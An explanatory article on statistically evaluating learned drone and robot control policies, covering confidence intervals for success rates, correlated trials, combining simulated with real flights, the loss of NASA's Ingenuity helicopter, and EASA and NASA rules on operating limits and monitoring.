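Suppose the 2.59 kg drone crosses the hills in 18 of 20 real flights. The usual textbook confidence interval, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, runs from 77% to 103%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. If all 20 flights succeed, the same formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls this approximation unreliable for rates near 0% and 100% and recommends the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval.

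The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every true success rate that the result does not make too surprising. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower end of the interval is 68.3%, the true success rate at which the drone would succeed in 18 or more of 20 trials only 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of exactly 18 successes is 2.0%, of 19 about 0.45% and of 20 about 0.05%. The upper end is 98.8%, so 18 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

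*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rates of learned policies because, for any number of trials and any true rate, a 95% interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is often a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower but lacks this guarantee. For ten successes in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 69%. Each of the ten trials in that paper was a separately generated and trained policy, so the interval describes how often the method produces a good policy, not how often one policy succeeds.

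A drone with a true success rate $p$ completes all $n$ flights with probability $p^n$. For 20 flights, this probability is about 5% when $p$ is 86%, so a drone that completes all 20 has a one-sided 95% lower bound of 86% on its success rate. The lower bound is 83.2% for a two-sided 95% interval, which allots half of the 5% to the upper end. The one-sided bound suits someone who only needs to know how low the success rate might be.

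| Flights without a failure | Failure rate is below (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Beyond the first few rows, the bound is close to three divided by the number of flights. A single failure raises the number of flights needed for the 1% bound from 299 to about 470.

Comparing two policies usually takes more flights than people expect. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives a smaller example, in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 runs of a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the first policy is better is roughly 90%. With ten times as many runs and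 the same percentages, the first policy would almost certainly be better. Reports should therefore give the counts, because "83% against 65%" describes both cases.

A team that checks the score after every flight and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more often than the interval's stated error rate. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies within 10 to 50 trials, using up to 32% fewer than other methods with the same guarantees.

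### Ten flights on one windy day

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* meets this assumption by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode. Experimenters can't reset the weather in real trials. Ten flights on one afternoon share much the same wind, and a policy that fails in that wind once will probably fail in it again. *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation as other reasons robot trials may be correlated.

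The within-day correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar the outcomes of two flights on the same day are, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for outcomes that are always the same. Suppose the drone succeeds in 80% of flights overall and $\rho$ is 0.3. After one success, another flight that day succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 86%. After one failure, another flight that day succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

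If a team makes $m$ flights a day, the correlation multiplies the variance of the average by $1+(m-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of flights by this factor gives the number of independent flights that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten flights on each of five days and $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 50 flights count as 13.5 independent flights, or about 14. The table shows the result for 50 successes in 50 flights.

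| Correlation within a day | 50 flights count as | Success rate is above (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 80% |
| 1 | 5 | 55% |

More flights on the same five days add little information. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same day, they can never count as more than 5/0.3, or about 17, independent flights. Spreading the 50 flights over 25 days, two a day, makes them count as about 38.

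The correction depends on $\rho$, and five days are too few to estimate it well. A perfect record gives no information about $\rho$, because every flight ended the same way. The team then has to take a value from earlier flights with a less reliable policy, or use the bottom row, which treats each day as one trial. The correction is also only approximate for bounds this far from the average.

### Adding simulated flights to real ones

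Pooling these few real flights with simulated ones can bias the estimated success rate. Suppose the drone succeeds in 80 of 100 real flights and 4,500 of 5,000 simulated ones. The pooled rate is 89.8%, with an interval of less than one point either side, but it is probably wrong for real flights because the simulated flights outnumber them 50 to 1.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the simulator without trusting it. Some conditions are flown both in simulation and in reality, and the average difference corrects the simulated score for all the others. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies the method to robots. In its simplest form the estimate is

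$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X'_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

Here $X'_1,\dots,X'_N$ are the conditions tested only in simulation, $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the paired conditions, $f$ is the simulated score and $Y_i$ is the real score. The second term is called the *rectifier*. If the simulator overstates success by ten points on average, the first term is ten points too high, the rectifier averages minus ten points, and the error cancels. This correction works however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the paired conditions are a random sample from the same population as the rest.

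For the drone, the team could pair each outdoor flight with a simulation of the same flight in the wind that masts recorded. The masts would have to run all season so that the team could pick flight times and routes at random and simulate thousands of others. If the team cancels the windiest of the chosen flights, the estimate applies only to days when it is willing to fly.

Suppose the simulated drone crosses on 88 of the 100 paired flights and the real one on 80. The rectifier is −0.08 and the estimate is 90% − 8% = 82%. The estimate's precision depends on whether the simulated and real drones fail on the same flights. The table compares two invented simulators with identical totals, treating the real flights as independent.

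| Paired flights | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 78 | 70 |
| Success only in reality | 2 | 10 |
| Success only in simulation | 10 | 18 |
| Failure in both | 10 | 2 |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 82% ± 6.7 points | 82% ± 10.3 points |

The 100 real flights alone give 80% ± 7.8 points. Simulator A narrows the interval about as much as 39 more real flights would. Simulator B makes it wider, because its failures have almost nothing to do with the real ones, so subtracting its scores only adds noise. With plenty of simulated flights, simulation helps only if

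$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Y-f(X)\big)<\operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The variance of the difference is 0.114 for A and 0.274 for B, compared with 0.16 for the real scores. To be of any use, a simulator with these totals needs a correlation with the real scores across flights above about 0.41. The correlation is 0.58 for A and slightly below zero for B. This is a different correlation from the one in paired tests of several policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give no information about which flights a particular policy will fail.

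In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired evaluations at a time and added hundreds of simulated ones. They calculated intervals that hold for any number of trials, as long as scores lie between 0 and 1, instead of using the normal approximation above.

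| Policy and test | Correlation, simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the top row, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the 60 evaluations averaged five real runs, so this improvement applies to a test of 300 real runs. Adding more simulations soon stops helping, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the rectifier.

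The bottom row matters most for a nearly finished product. The policy did well from those three positions, and the simulator could not capture the small differences that remained. Similarly, a drone that crosses safely on almost every flight may have a few remaining failures that depend on details the simulator lacks. The experiments also only loosely satisfy the method's main assumption. The real objects were a collection of about 120, while the extra simulated ones came from a separate library of 3D models, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real set. If the two collections differ in difficulty, the rectifier does not remove the resulting error.

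*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same two-part estimate for fine robot-arm tasks, with simulated scenes reconstructed from the real ones. Choosing trials carefully can also reduce the number of real trials needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) picks which combinations of camera angle, table height and object position to test next, within a limit of 100 real trials. These trials are not a random sample, so a team cannot apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to them directly.

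### Ingenuity's last flight

A long run of successes is also weak evidence of how an agent will perform on terrain the run did not include. NASA, for example, planned up to five test flights in 30 days for its Ingenuity Mars helicopter. The helicopter made 72 flights in almost three years, and the last one, on 18 January 2024, destroyed its rotors.

Ingenuity's navigation was conventional software, not a learned policy. It tracked features such as rocks and ridges in images from a downward-facing camera and used their movement to work out the helicopter's speed and position. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the engineers designed the system for flat, pebbly ground. That was more than enough for the five planned flights. By Flight 72, the helicopter had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few features to track.

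Flight 70, four weeks earlier, had been a warning. Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had ever flown over, its navigation system had trouble tracking the smooth ground, and it landed roughly. NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) shows the sand from 12 metres up.

Ingenuity's Flight 72 was meant to be a short vertical hop. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. The helicopter needed a good estimate of its speed to land gently, and photographs taken afterwards indicate that it was moving fast sideways when it touched down. NASA JPL thinks it most likely struck the slope of a ripple and tipped, and that the sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades and snapped all four.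 Investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, and they say that other scenarios also fit the data. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told a briefing reported by SpaceNews that steep local slopes may have contributed along with the bland terrain.

Ingenuity had survived 71 flights before Flight 72. If those flights had been independent and flown in similar conditions, the one-sided bound would have put its chance of surviving the next one above 96%. But that figure would have applied to the mix of terrain those flights covered. For landing on wide, smooth sand, the most relevant evidence was Flight 70.

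### Turning results into operating limits

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says an applicant has to define an *operational domain*, the conditions under which the whole system is meant to work, including geography and weather. A more detailed *operational design domain* covers the learned part and guides the choice of training data and the monitoring in service. For the drone in the hills, the first version might look like this (the test conditions are invented):

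| Condition | Covered by real flights | Limit | How the team detects a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wind at flight height | 2 to 10 m/s | 10 m/s | Forecast before take-off, wind estimate in flight |
| Ridge height | 40 to 100 m | 100 m | Map check when planning the route |
| Ground | Grass and bare rock | No forest, snow or water | Recent images of the route |
| Place | Three valleys | Those valleys | Satellite position |

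Separate limits can still allow untested combinations. If every flight over the 100-metre ridges took place in winds below 7 metres per second, the table would still permit a crossing in winds of 10 metres per second, which nobody has tried. Ridge height and wind interact strongly, so results from the lower winds may not apply. EASA's paper allows for this by letting the permitted range of one condition depend on the value of another. For example, the drone's wind limit could be 10 metres per second over ridges up to 60 metres and 7 over higher ones.

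NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a model's *domain of validation* as the region of inputs within which its results compare well with a reference, such as measurements of the real system. The model's *limits* are wider and cover every input for which it still runs. For example, a simulator may run in winds of 14 metres per second, but if the team has compared it with real flights only up to 10, its results above 10 are extrapolation. The standard also distinguishes between what a model was built for, what its owners formally allow, and how people actually use it. A team might allow its simulator to be used for choosing between policies but not for estimating a crash rate.

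The standard sets out what a team must do and record, but not how to do it. It applies to a project only when the project's rules invoke it, although NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions. NASA (2026) has since revised the accompanying handbook, adding guidance on AI models and on writing statements of permitted use.

EASA's guidance has a similar gap between aims and methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned part.

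### Monitoring the limits

A written limit protects the drone only if something detects when the drone is about to cross it. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, list two tasks for such monitoring: supervising the environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training data.

The drone's monitor could reuse the wind estimate of an adaptive policy. The estimator in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* was off by about 1 metre per second at any given moment. For a wind limit of 10 metres per second, the monitor should send the drone home when the estimate reaches about 8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true wind at that reading would exceed 10 only about 3% of the time. An error in the simulated drag would skew the estimate and reduce this margin.

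The monitor also has to act while the agent can still respond safely. Ingenuity's software ran out of features to track about a second after the descent began, and it had no other way to measure sideways speed well enough. A warning then would probably have come too late, but checking images of the landing area before take-off might have helped. For the drone, a wind alarm is more useful on the approach to a ridge, while the drone can still turn round, than behind it.

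In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that a regulator could ask an applicant. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect worsening performance or a shift in the data after deployment.

### Widening use in stages

Suppose the team wants to raise the wind limit from 10 to 12 metres per second and to show with 95% confidence that the success rate in the new band is at least 90%. Flights in calmer air do not count towards this. If no flight fails, the team needs the equivalent of 29 independent flights. With a within-day correlation of 0.3, it would need 19 days of two flights each or 11 days of ten. If only one day in ten has wind in the right band, even 11 days of flying take about four months. Simulation can help the team choose which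 band to try next and identify where failures are likely. The random paired flights described above can shorten the test if the simulator predicts them well enough.

The team has to set the rules for counting trials beforehand. If a safety pilot takes over, the flight should count as a failure, because otherwise the record will reflect the pilot's skill. Retraining the policy starts the count again, because the earlier flights tested a different policy. *Physical AI* notes that even changing the control rate, or how much recent data the policy receives, alters the system under test.

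Supervision can also decrease in stages. EASA's three levels are systems that assist a person, systems that act while a person oversees and can override them, and advanced automation with remote monitoring or no monitoring. A drone could fly its first season in each new valley with a pilot ready to take over, and fly without one only once its record is long enough to support that.

The rules for learned flight controllers are still incomplete. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper leaves out reinforcement learning, advanced automation and models that keep learning in service. EASA said it would at first accept no systems trained on labelled examples in the two most critical classes of airborne equipment. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. Its formal rulemaking is a separate process. Ryan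 (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first proposal, published in November 2025. That proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.
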